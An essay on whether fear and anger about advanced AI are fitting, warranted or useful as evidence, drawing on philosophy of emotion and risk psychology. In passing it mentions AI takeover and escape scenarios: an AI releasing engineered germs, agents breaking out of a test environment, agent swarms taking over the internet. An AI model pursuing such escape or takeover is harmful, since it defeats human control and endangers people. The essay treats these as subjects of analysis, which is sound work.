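# Fear and anger as inputs to judgments about advanced AI risk

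## What it means for fear or anger to be rational

Fear and anger are common responses to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates, who argue that it carries a serious risk of catastrophe and call for strong action, are often afraid of the technology or angry with the companies that build it. Sceptics, who think the risk is small, remote or overstated, often cite those feelings as a reason to discount the warnings. The dispute is a case of an older one in philosophy and psychology about when an emotion responds to something real, whether it can be evidence, and how it distorts judgment.

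In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Suppose two people, Ruth and Martin, both accept this figure. Ruth is so terrified that she sleeps badly, reads about AI for hours and has trouble thinking about anything else. Martin is calm and has just raised his pension contributions.

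Both kinds of people exist. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, wrote in a 2023 essay that he had met some colleagues who were "viscerally freaked-out" and many others who accepted the argument but felt little. The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), restated the figure as an almost 90 per cent chance that humans would still exist, and advised readers to make the most of it. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, published the same month, Oliver (2026) described seeing people in London reading books.

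Ruth and Martin agree about the probability, so neither can accuse the other of misjudging it. If one of them is irrational, it must be because of how the feeling relates to the danger, to the evidence, or to the rest of that person's life. Perhaps neither is irrational. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explained that he had joined an advisory panel on AI safety because he did not know how much he ought to worry. That "ought" has several meanings, and people who argue about AI and emotion tend to switch between them.

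### What fear and anger are about

An emotion has an object, as when Martin is afraid of a motorbike or Ruth is angry with her brother. Philosophers distinguish this particular object from a "formal object", the feature that every instance of an emotion has to do with, such as danger for fear, loss for sadness and wrongdoing for anger. Fear presents the motorbike as dangerous, and anger presents the brother as having done wrong. An emotion, unlike a headache, can therefore be criticised for presenting its object wrongly. Díaz and Reuter's *Feeling the right way* gives the example of a person who is afraid of butterflies. Others can point out to that person that butterflies are harmless.

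A minority of theorists deny that emotions represent anything. On their view, fear is an impulse to get away and does not represent anything as dangerous. Andrea Scarantino and Ronald de Sousa, in their survey of the field for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), think this view has trouble explaining why, once we learn that fear made someone run, we still ask whether there was anything to run from.

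### Four ways to assess an emotion

An emotion is **fitting** if its object really has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. A swimmer's fear of a nearby shark is fitting because the shark is dangerous. Likewise, fear of advanced AI is fitting if advanced AI is dangerous, whether or not a catastrophe happens. A plane with a failing engine is dangerous even if the pilot lands it, so reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would not by itself prove that Ruth had been wrong to be afraid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ordinary fear of flying as unfitting because accidents are so unlikely, although planes do sometimes crash. But a flight with a one-in-ten chance of crashing would clearly be dangerous, so if the 10% figure is right, some fear of AI is fitting.

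In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason argues that a fitting emotion must also be in proportion to its object. Mason imagines a man, Tony, whose fear correctly registers that a danger is mild but who still overreacts. He can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. Mason concludes that a fitting emotion must represent its object accurately and involve a motivation that the right kind of reasons support. Many philosophers require only accuracy. They would have to say either that Ruth's sleeplessness is an effect of her fear and not part of it, or that she represents the danger as greater than Martin does, whatever number she gives.

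On Mason's account, a critic can say directly that Ruth's fear is too strong or that Martin's is too weak. But Mason allows that a range of strengths may be proportionate to the same object, and if the range is wide, both fears may fall within it. Mason also distinguishes an episode of emotion from a disposition to have one. Martin may well be disposed to feel afraid whenever he thinks about AI, but seldom think about it.

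An emotion is **warranted** if the person's evidence supports it, whether or not it fits. If the shark were a realistic replica steered remotely by marine biologists, the swimmer's fear would not fit, but it would still be reasonable. Much public fear of AI rests on testimony, so it too can be reasonable even if it doesn't fit. Oliver says he is no expert and asks what choice he has but to believe the serious people who insist the risk is real. If they are mistaken, his fear is warranted but does not fit.

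Gold (2026) disputes this step in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that most people who hear "10%" from someone with "alignment science" in his job title take it for an expert estimate, when nobody has the relevant expertise. If Gold is right, the replica was not realistic enough to excuse the swimmer. Conversely, someone who fears AI only because of a film has an unwarranted fear, but it may still be fitting. For anger, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan sets a stricter standard. She calls anger "apt" only if it is fitting, is based on a reason the angry person has, and is proportionate to that reason.

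Evidence bears on feelings as well as beliefs, and a person's feelings may not match their beliefs. Many people fear flying while believing it is safe. Martin, by contrast, believes there is a serious danger but does not feel it. Carlsmith describes spending years in that state. Nuclear war made him picture charred cities, but AI made him think of nano-bots, which he found hard to picture. At first he took his calm as a sign that the argument might be faulty. He later gave it less weight, partly because most people feel just as calm about their own eventual death, which is certain. This is a good reason not to infer from Martin's calm that the danger isn't real, though it does not show that he ought to be frightened.

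A **prudential** reason for or against an emotion comes from its effects on one's own well-being. A job candidate's anger at an interviewer may fit what the interviewer said but lose the candidate the job. A student whose dread of AI makes her fail her exams has a strong prudential reason to feel less of it, but that reason has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The philosopher James Fritz argues that the conflict between what is fitting and what is prudent is nearly inescapable for anxiety.

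Unfitting emotions can also be useful. Scarantino and de Sousa describe a customer without a receipt who shouts at a blameless clerk and gets his refund. In another of their cases, a man panics in a burning house, ignores the fireman's directions and runs through the one door that leads nowhere. His fear is fitting and his aim is sensible, but panic makes him choose a bad way to pursue it. A frightened voter who backs the first law with "AI safety" in its title may be making the same mistake.

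**Morally right.** Some emotions are wrong to feel, or to feel in full, because of what they do to other people or what they express. Mason discusses a recently widowed parent whose full grief would fit the loss but harm the children, to whom the parent still has obligations. A mother who expects an AI catastrophe has a similar reason to restrain her terror around a six-year-old. Anger at a chief executive might fit what he did but still be wrong to dwell on if it is likely to lead to threats against his family.

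These assessments are easier to separate in theory than in conversation. Díaz and Reuter gave 239 people a story about Tom, who trembles, sweats and walks faster on his way to work. About half read that the cause was an unleashed pitbull, and the rest read that it was a little poodle wagging its tail. On a 1 to 7 scale of agreement that Tom was afraid, the pitbull group averaged 6.68 and the poodle group 5.39. In the poodle group, 31 of 119 people did not agree that he was afraid, compared with 2 of 120 in the pitbull group. Most people in both groups agreed that Tom was afraid, and the study was about dogs, not AI. But if the pattern carries over, an advocate may see fear in Ruth where a sceptic sees something else, because they already disagree about the danger. Whether they describe her as afraid is then not independent evidence for either side.

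### The moralistic fallacy and its prudential counterpart

In 2000 Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named the inference from "it is wrong to feel this" to "this feeling does not fit" the "moralistic fallacy". Examples are concluding that a cruel joke is not funny because it would be wrong to laugh at it, or that a death was not so great a loss because the widowed parent ought not to grieve so much. The error is obvious when the inference is spelled out like this. *The good fit* (Yao 2023) separates two mistakes in such reasoning. One is to think that a feeling is inaccurate because it is wrong to feel it, which is like thinking that a belief is false because it is wicked to hold. The other is to offer a moral reason where only evidence is relevant. An AI example would be "these researchers mean well and it is ungracious to be angry with them, so they have done nothing wrong."

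The more common error about fear has the same form but starts from a prudential premise, inferring "there is nothing to fear" from "panic is harmful". Panic may well be harmful, as it was in the burning house, but the house was still on fire. Sharp (2026) separates the two claims in *Some of All Fears*, calling AI anxiety rational and the public conversation of the preceding ten days "absurd and irresponsible". Gold also endorses a complaint that technologists who spread fear are behaving irresponsibly, but only his separate argument, that nobody has the expertise to give such numbers, bears on whether the fear is warranted.

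Advocates can make the error in reverse. Fear might get people to act, but that does not mean there is something to be afraid of. Nor does a real danger make panic useful. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) supports his title mostly with the record of people who forecast rapid AI progress. That record is evidence about AI, but it does not show whether panic would help.

Yao thinks D'Arms and Jacobson find the fallacy in too many places. For Aristotle, part of being virtuous is having accurate emotions, so it isn't a confusion to judge accuracy and character together. Facts about character can also be evidence about whether an emotion is accurate. Yao borrows a case from Iris Murdoch, in which a woman who despises her daughter-in-law reflects that she herself may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. A friend who reminds Ruth that she has expected disaster all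 her life gives her similar evidence. It is a fair reason for Ruth to go back to the arguments about AI, but it can't replace them.

Yao adds that judging whether an emotion is fitting always involves a judgment about values, since death in battle merits fear only if life and safety are worth as much as we think. This makes little practical difference for fear of AI, because almost everyone in the dispute agrees that extinction would be terrible. It matters more for anger, because people disagree about what counts as a wrong.

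The whole idea of fit is also open to doubt. D'Arms and Jacobson argue that anger is sometimes fitting because it reflects a concern that humans could hardly get rid of and that shows up throughout their moral lives. In a review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, Olson (2023) points out that hostility to strangers may be just as deeply rooted. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies, and Olson asks why it could not undermine anger as well.

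### Where a feeling comes from, and what it does in a judgment

Ruth's fear might have come from something other than AI. Psychologists call an emotion integral when the thing being judged causes it, and incidental when something else causes it and it carries over into the judgment. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) imagine a charity worker asking someone in a park to help Rokia, a starving seven-year-old. What the person feels on seeing Rokia's photograph is integral to the decision, while their good mood from the sunshine and ice cream is incidental. People often cannot tell the two apart, so they mistake a mood for a reaction to whatever they are judging. In one classic experiment, the effect of mood on judgment disappeared once the researchers drew attention to the mood's real cause, such as a rainy day.

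Dread is integral to a judgment about AI catastrophe when it comes from reading about how an AI system could escape its makers' control, and incidental when it is left over from a medical test. Some incidental emotions look integral. Gowers reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave two reasons for leaving research to work on AI safety: he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, and he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Gowers doesn't suggest that Tsimerman confused the two, but if someone let grief over a lost career raise her estimate of the risk of extinction, the grief would be incidental to that estimate even though AI had caused it. An integral emotion may still not be fitting, as with Tony's fear, which was about the right thing but too strong.

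Even an integral emotion can play different roles in a judgment. It may serve as evidence, as when Ruth feels dread while reading about AI and takes the dread as a sign that something is wrong. Treating dread as evidence makes most sense on the perceptual theory, which holds that emotions present values and dangers to us much as sight presents colours and shapes.

Even if fear is a poor detector of danger, it may usefully guide attention. De Sousa has argued that emotions spare us from sorting through endless irrelevant facts. Someone afraid of a bear, for example, thinks only about escape routes. Michael Brady, whom Scarantino and de Sousa also discuss, adds that fear prompts people to find out whether it fits the situation. A wedding guest nervous about giving a toast begins to wonder whether it is really so dangerous, and whether a brilliant toast matters that much. But fear can also make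 people overlook evidence, as love does when a lover misses every sign of deceit. Ruth may read each alarming story and skip the reassuring ones.

Or the emotion may be a response to a judgment already made. Müller (2018) holds in *Emotion as Position-Taking* that emotions are responses of this kind. A woman fears an approaching motorbike because it already looks threatening to her, and her fear is a stand she takes towards the threat. Müller argues that the fear cannot be how she notices the threat, because "one cannot apprehend what one has already apprehended."

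This distinction is probably the most useful one for the AI dispute, because it exposes a kind of double counting. If Ruth believed the researcher's figure and then became afraid, her fear gives her no further reason to believe it. A sceptic who discounts the figure because Ruth is afraid makes a corresponding mistake, since her fear came after her judgment and cannot have produced it. The fear may still keep her from revising that judgment now.

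### The claim about AI, and what divides the positions

Advocates use "AI catastrophe" to mean human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper considers four ways that could happen. The science might prove too hard, governments might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. Sceptics expect at least one of these to hold, or reject the framing; Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of destruction a story imposed by the AI industry. No track record can settle the matter. As Gold says,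 nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a history of predicting one. Bregman can cite forecasters who were right, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2021 that AI agents would be browsing the web and doing tasks on their own by 2026. But those successes concern what AI can do, so they support the first premise much more than the second. The sceptics also lack a track record, because each of the four routes to survival is a forecast about something without precedent.

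When frequencies are missing, people rely more on judgment, so their feelings can do more to help or mislead them. The Stoics thought that even fear of a tiger involves a false judgment about what matters, and would tell Ruth to set her fear aside. Others think she may be noticing something that Martin has missed, or that people who cannot feel afraid of an unprecedented danger should learn to. Whether anger is warranted depends on what AI developers have done and what they knew when they did it. It is also unclear how much fear a one-in-ten chance merits when that estimate is itself so uncertain. Psychologists can measure how far, and in which direction, fear and anger shift an estimate of risk. It is harder to establish whose reasoning about AI follows their wishes, since both those who warn and those who reassure have something to gain. Anyone who has to decide what to do about AI needs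 a way to weigh Ruth's terror or Martin's calm when either of them offers it as an argument.

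## The case for setting fear aside

In the week of September 2026 when the 10% figure became news, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) called the claim that AI might soon kill us all "vague and unfalsifiable" in *Fear Is Not an Argument*. He granted that it might be true and that credentialed people believe it, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing. Eight days later, Sharp also called the fears of AI leaders vague and unfalsifiable. He thought these leaders amplified every scrap of evidence on their side, while readers with jobs and families had no time to check it and were "understandably freaked out". Sharp accepts that the leaders are sincere but doubts that anyone should defer to them.

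The best argument for setting fear aside applies even when the fear is reasonable. If Ruth's fear came from evidence, such as the news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment, Martin can weigh that news himself, and giving weight to her fear as well would count the news twice. If her fear came from a film or a week of bad sleep, it has no connection with how likely an AI catastrophe is. Either way, Martin has no reason to give the fear itself any weight in his estimate. Someone who accepts this argument can still agree that Ruth's fear is fitting, and may even share it. Doctors do something similar when they keep their affection for a patient out of the prognosis.

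The Stoics went further. They thought only bad character can truly harm us, so they allowed the wise person no fear at all, only a calm caution. Hardly anyone in the dispute about AI would agree that extinction does no real harm, but the modern case for setting fear aside depends only on the distinction between fear and caution. A person can take precautions against a danger without using fear to judge its size. Most of the evidence for the modern case comes from psychologists, who have found conditions that change how afraid people are without changing the danger.

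### Reading a risk off a feeling

People asked how risky AI is may instead answer an easier question, how AI makes them feel. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues named this shortcut the affect heuristic. Thinking of a technology gives people a good or bad feeling before they weigh any evidence, and they then use that feeling to judge both the risks and the benefits. A technology that feels bad therefore seems more dangerous and less useful than one that feels good.

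Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). People who rated a technology's risks high tended to rate its benefits low, and the link grew stronger when they had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, people read only about the risks or only about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who came to rate the benefits higher tended to rate the risks lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks.

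An illustrator who is furious that an AI company trained its models on her drawings may give a high chance of extinction, although she has learned nothing from this about whether people could control a far more powerful system. A programmer who loves his coding assistant will lean the other way. This is a reason to discount both dread and delight, and a sceptic who discounts only dread will end up with an estimate that is too low. Feelings can complicate estimates in other ways too. In experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, angry people gave lower estimates of risk than frightened ones. People also often feel surprisingly little about very large numbers of deaths.

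### Vivid stories and frightened experts

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called availability. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, when asthma killed about twenty times as many. Tornadoes are easier to recall because they get on the news. Almost everyone can recall an AI catastrophe from a film, though nobody can remember a real one. The columnist Neil Steinberg put the title question of *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* to Google's chatbot, Gemini. Gemini began by setting aside *The Terminator* and a sudden nuclear strike, which Steinberg admitted was exactly what he had first imagined.

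Written forecasts can have the same effect. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, begins with a scene from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In it, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs, triggers the germs with a chemical spray in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors in their bunkers. Each added detail makes the scene easier to picture but less likely, because every detail has to come true for the scene to happen as described.

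People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave estimates about three times as high, though every case that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one.

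But the case for AI risk doesn't depend on the spray, because many different stories would make its two premises true. Similarly, any one person is very unlikely to win a lottery, even when someone almost certainly will. A lack of vividness can also reduce fear. Carlsmith's trouble picturing nano-bots may have helped keep him calm.

If advocates describe a detailed catastrophe, they give people something vivid to fear, but if they stay general, opponents call them vague. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend their AI company against critics who say its work will destroy the world, and complain that these critics have no standard argument to answer. The complaint is fair, and an advocate can meet it by giving reasons for the general claim and offering any scenario only as an example of how it could come true.

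Fear also passes from person to person. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill confesses to a prank from his first year as a student. In the week before finals, he and some friends walked into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. People ejected their disks, pulled out cables, screamed and lost their work. When the friends admitted the prank, some people refused to believe them. Cantrill sees the same process behind the 10% figure, which Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, put forward and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, endorsed. He thinks Coxon probably caught his fear from someone else, and that as such fear spreads, the number of frightened experts "becomes its own kind of evidence".

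People can pick up fear from their colleagues, so the number of experts who are afraid may overstate how many have checked the argument. The fear of forty researchers reflects something like forty checks if each of them worked through the argument, but only one if thirty-nine of them are afraid because of the fortieth. People pick up calm from their colleagues too, so anyone who discounts researchers' fear for this reason should also discount their calm.

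### Fear that ignores the odds

People can know the exact odds of a bad outcome and still fear it almost as much when the odds are low as when they are high. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argues that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. They will then pay almost any price for protection, and nearly as much to remove a tiny chance of harm as a large one.

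Sunstein drew on an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee described in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to state how much they would pay to avoid it. For some the outcome was a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and for others it was the loss of $20. Some people in each group faced a 1% chance and the rest a 99% chance. These were the median answers:

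| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |

When the probability rose from 1% to 99%, people offered 18 times as much to avoid the loss of money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about ten cents, yet people offered $7.

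The experiment suggests that the strength of a fear is a poor guide to the odds. It does not show that fear makes people misjudge probabilities, because the participants knew them. If dread is nearly as strong at 1% as at 99%, nobody can infer the chance of a catastrophe from the strength of Ruth's dread. She might feel much the same if the researcher had put the chance at 0.1%. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson made this charge against people who fear AI, writing that with strong enough fear "any chance feels too high".

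But fear may not be the explanation. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argued in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010) that people can easily work out 1% of $20 but have no obvious way to work out 1% of a shock, or of anything else they don't think of as a number. If this is right, calm people will be about as insensitive to the odds of extinction as frightened ones, and Martin would have to do the multiplication even if he stayed calm.

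Strong alarm doesn't always mean that someone has ignored the odds, either. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that a 1% chance of failure would be enough to keep people off a plane. Sunstein worried mostly about very small risks, far below 10%. It is fair to accuse someone of ignoring the odds if they would demand the same measures at one in a million, but Ruth may simply accept the 10% figure.

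### Wariness of unfamiliar minds

Hanson's main argument is that much of the fear of AI is an old fear of outsiders. He suggests that people are warier of things the more unfamiliar they are, including creatures unlike themselves, and tend to side with the familiar against the strange. Something both strange and powerful can be viscerally frightening. Hanson would prefer us to think of AIs as our "mind children", descendants who could inherit our humour, laws and markets.

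The argument for setting fear aside is strong because a fear of outsiders would arise whether or not they were dangerous. Some of the strangers our ancestors met carried weapons or diseases, so a habit of wariness could have been useful even if it was usually mistaken. People with that habit will fear a friendly alien mind as readily as a hostile one, so their fear won't help them tell the two apart.

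Some of Hanson's readers thought the instinct might still be right about AI. One wrote that if advanced AIs behaved like predators, parasites or enemy warriors, people would be right to treat them as enemies, and that they were very unlikely to belong with our descendants. The history of human instincts can't settle that prediction about AI systems. Unfamiliarity can also be a good reason for care by itself. A bank has reason to be careful about lending to an applicant it knows nothing about, and people have a similar reason to be careful with a powerful system when they don't know what it will aim at.

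Today's AI also probably doesn't trigger this instinct. When Steinberg asked a chatbot about human extinction, it answered within seconds in fluent English. If people are wary of what seems strange, as Hanson describes, they may fear AI too little, because it sounds like a helpful colleague even though nobody fully understands how it works.

### A limited capacity for worry

Fear of AI could also do damage by using up worry that people need for other things. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) accept that an AI far more intelligent than humans is possible and might arrive soon. But they borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which worrying more about one thing leaves less worry for others, and argue that charismatic threats get more than their share. People care a great deal about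 the Siberian tiger and very little about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça compare Skynet, the AI that launches nuclear weapons in the *Terminator* films, to the tiger and climate change to the mole-rat.

Agar and Vilaça separate two causes of increased worry. One is new evidence, such as a climate report or, they think, the abilities of ChatGPT. The other is anything that moves people without giving them evidence, such as a gripping film. They suspect that films explain part of the recent rise in worry about AI, and that people may therefore worry about it more than they should. But they do not estimate the risk, and without an estimate nobody can tell how much worry would be right. They allow that a film about climate change might bring public worry closer to the proper level even if it offers no evidence. By the same reasoning, the *Terminator* films could have done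 this for AI.

Other writers made similar arguments in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe in extinction will miss real risks such as economic upheaval. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI carries many real risks but thought constant attention to "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Noah Smith also thinks exaggerated risks divert attention, but when he wrote Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, he wasn't concerned about this because so few people believed that chatbots would kill everyone. That reason is much weaker now that millions of people have heard the 10% figure.

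Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed news headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. A few headlines are limited exposure, and a parliament with time for only one AI bill may still have to choose between the two. But Agar and Vilaça themselves observe that 8.1 billion people can divide the work of worrying, with some attending to the climate and others to something else.

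Even if people's capacity for worry is small, this argument is about where to direct it and has no bearing on the size of the danger.

### Past false alarms

Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, points out that apocalyptic warnings about technology have a poor record, and accuses the AI industry of spreading scare stories because they bring in attention and investment. Lemire goes straight from Bengio's beliefs to the year-2000 bug. Older programs stored the year as two digits, so people expected computers to mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail at midnight, but little happened. A sceptic may conclude that many experts can sincerely fear something that turns out to do little harm.

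Perhaps little went wrong when 2000 arrived because programmers had fixed the Y2K bug. According to an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the story behind the hyperbolic headlines was mostly about people confronting the risks of a computerised world. The bug was certainly real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. But according to Crooked Timber's *The AI boom in electricity demand*, a serious problem would have caused widespread failures well before 1 January 2000. Italy and some other countries also spent much less on repairs and had few serious failures, though foreign suppliers had already fixed a good deal of the software they used. The repairs probably explain only part of why so little went wrong.

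Christ and Pop Culture's *No, Y2K Wasn't a World-Ending Disaster* recalls that most of the bleakest Y2K predictions, such as planes falling from the sky, came from the media, while the technology sector warned of serious disruption to daily life. Bengio's warning is different because eminent computer scientists are making the bleakest prediction about AI themselves. Programmers in 1999 also knew what the fault was, when it would strike and how to repair it. Nobody has a comparable repair for a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, so even if the programmers did prevent a Y2K disaster, their success offers limited comfort about AI.

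Sharp's example is closer to AI catastrophe. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version. Sharp recalls that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, was among those who thought the full version too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Sharp treats the episode as part of nearly a decade of "hand-wringing over relatively innocuous technology".

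OpenAI's fear, however, was that people would use programs like GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, not that GPT-2 would kill anyone. In 2024 the company reported stopping five covert influence operations that used its later models, though it did not think the models had won them much of an audience. So the 2019 warning was early, and perhaps exaggerated, but it was right about the kind of misuse to expect. People whose warnings are often early deserve less trust about dates. Sharp also quotes Amodei's worry, from September 2026, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Amodei hedged it, but it has a deadline and a describable outcome, so it is less vague than Sharp's general complaint suggests.

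Anyone who counts failed alarms against fear should also count sceptics' failed reassurances against calm. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, lists occasions since 2019 on which, by his account, Pinker doubted that AI would become much more capable. In 2022 the two disagreed about whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's failure at sums as simple as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do such sums, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

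Extinction warnings are especially hard to judge by their track record. Any list that living people compile will contain only false alarms and unresolved cases, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. It is more useful to ask why a particular alarm was false. Agar and Vilaça recall that in 1910 people feared what might happen when Earth passed through the tail of Halley's Comet, and that there was less talk of the danger when the comet returned in 1986. Astronomers could explain that the gas in a comet's tail is far too thin to poison anyone. A similar explanation about AI would be more useful than a long list of past panics.

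### The arguments that remain

Sharp and Cantrill do offer some explanations of that kind. Sharp points out that most large companies keep offline backups, that a nuclear launch requires several people, and that biological weapons are very hard to make. Cantrill argues that engineering takes more than intelligence, because someone has to act in the physical world, and robots cannot yet do what the extinction stories require. These are objections to the claim that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity, and how frightened advocates are has no bearing on whether they can answer them.

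Sharp also writes that "some people are just crazy" and calls AI leaders "jittery and off-putting". If that is true, it may be a reason not to take their word for a number, but it is no objection to reasons they have written down for others to check. Cantrill makes a similar mistake in The Observation Deck when he tells people hearing the warnings for the first time that their "incredulity is warranted". He asks for extraordinary evidence because the claim is extraordinary, but if alarm gets no weight in an estimate, disbelief shouldn't either. How extraordinary the claim is depends on what people know about AI.

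Martin therefore has good reason to ignore how afraid Ruth is when he makes his estimate, at least where he can examine whatever frightened her. Ignoring her fear is harder to justify if it comes from something she has noticed but cannot yet put into words, because then he has nothing else to examine. If she writes her argument down, he can cross out every sentence about her sleepless nights, but he needs to check any reasons that remain.

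## The case for treating emotions as evidence

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research in which some of these nurses could not at first explain how they did it. The researchers then went through particular cases with the nurses and found a range of signs they had been responding to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who had dismissed a nurse's worry because she could not explain it would have ignored good evidence.

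Ruth's fear of AI could in principle be like that worry. Many philosophers claim more generally that being afraid of something gives a person at least some reason to believe it is dangerous, even if their fears have no record of being right.

### Emotions as perceptions

The usual argument for treating emotions as evidence is that they resemble sensory experiences. In *Emotion and Perception*, Tappolet (2016) imagines a huge dog leaping towards a walker on a lonely mountain lane. The dog causes his fear, just as a field of blue poppies causes someone to see blue, and neither person decides to have the experience. Either experience can be mistaken. Fear also varies in strength with its object, so intense fear may be appropriate towards a furious bull but not towards a mildly irritated cow. And fear can persist when the person knows better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still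 look unequal to someone who has measured them, and someone watching an angry tiger may likewise stay afraid while knowing that it is behind iron bars.

The perceptual theory of emotions treats an emotion as a way of perceiving what matters in a situation. Sabine Döring has used a version of it to explain how emotions can give people reasons to act. Robert Roberts compares having an emotion to seeing an ambiguous drawing as a duck or as a rabbit, except that what we see depends on what we care about, so a father will see his child near a busy road differently than a passing stranger will.

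Tappolet accepts that emotions are unlike sight in some ways. We have no sense organ for danger, and we have to see, remember or imagine something before we can fear it. Moods, plans and upbringing also affect what we feel. She replies that perception does not always need its own organ, since people can sense the position of their limbs without one. She doesn't mind if others prefer to call emotions "quasi-perceptions", as long as they agree that emotions present the world as being a certain way.

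Perceptual theorists hold that emotions can justify beliefs in the same way that perception does. A driver who sees a red light can justifiably believe it is red without first proving that his eyes work, unless he learns that his glasses make everything look red. Philosophers call this prima facie justification, which means that a belief is justified by default until something defeats it. On their view, a walker's fear of a dog justifies his belief that it is dangerous until its owner convinces him that it only wants to play. In *Affective justification*, Harrison (2021) describes growing support for this idea and applies it to anger, which can likewise justify the belief that one has been wronged.

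So Ruth's dread may justify, by default, her belief that AI is dangerous. But Tappolet calls default justification a minimal status that is not very hard to attain, and she thinks an emotion is only as well justified as whatever it rests on. If a trustworthy friend has told someone that a fierce-looking dog is a toothless puppy, and he fears its teeth anyway, his fear is unjustified. He can at least see the dog. Since nobody can see an AI catastrophe, Ruth's dread rests on what she has read, heard and imagined, and anyone who wants to know how well justified it is has to look at those. Ruth also can't infer a probability from her dread. AI would be dangerous even if the chance of extinction were one in fifty, so her feeling that it is dangerous doesn't show that the chance is one in ten.

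### What a probability leaves out

Emotions may be a better guide to the moral features of a risk than to its probability or size. The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that fear, sympathy and indignation help people notice what is morally important about a technology. Engineers often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. That calculation leaves out who bears the risk, who gets the benefits, and whether anyone asked the people who might be harmed. A mountaineer and a villager living below a badly built dam may face the same chance of dying this year, but only the mountaineer chose the risk. Most people feel this difference before they can explain it, and Roeser thinks such feelings are part of how we come to understand it.

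Paul Slovic's early research found that experts' ratings of a technology's risk roughly followed the number of deaths it caused, while lay people's ratings also depended on factors such as whether people chose to be exposed. Roeser concludes that the public is answering a broader question, about whether the risk is acceptable, rather than misunderstanding risk. She accepts that emotions can be mistaken, because people can be prejudiced or misinformed, so she thinks people should check their feelings against the science and against other feelings. Someone frightened of a power station, for example, might also consider how they feel about families who can't heat their homes.

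Ruth and Martin agree on the 10% figure, but it does not reflect the fact that a few companies are running the risk on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom have had no say. If this is partly why Ruth is upset, she is responding to something real that Martin's estimate could not include, however accurate it was. Similarly, the illustrator was furious that a company had trained its models on her drawings. Her anger may be a good guide to whether the company should have asked her, even though it was a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

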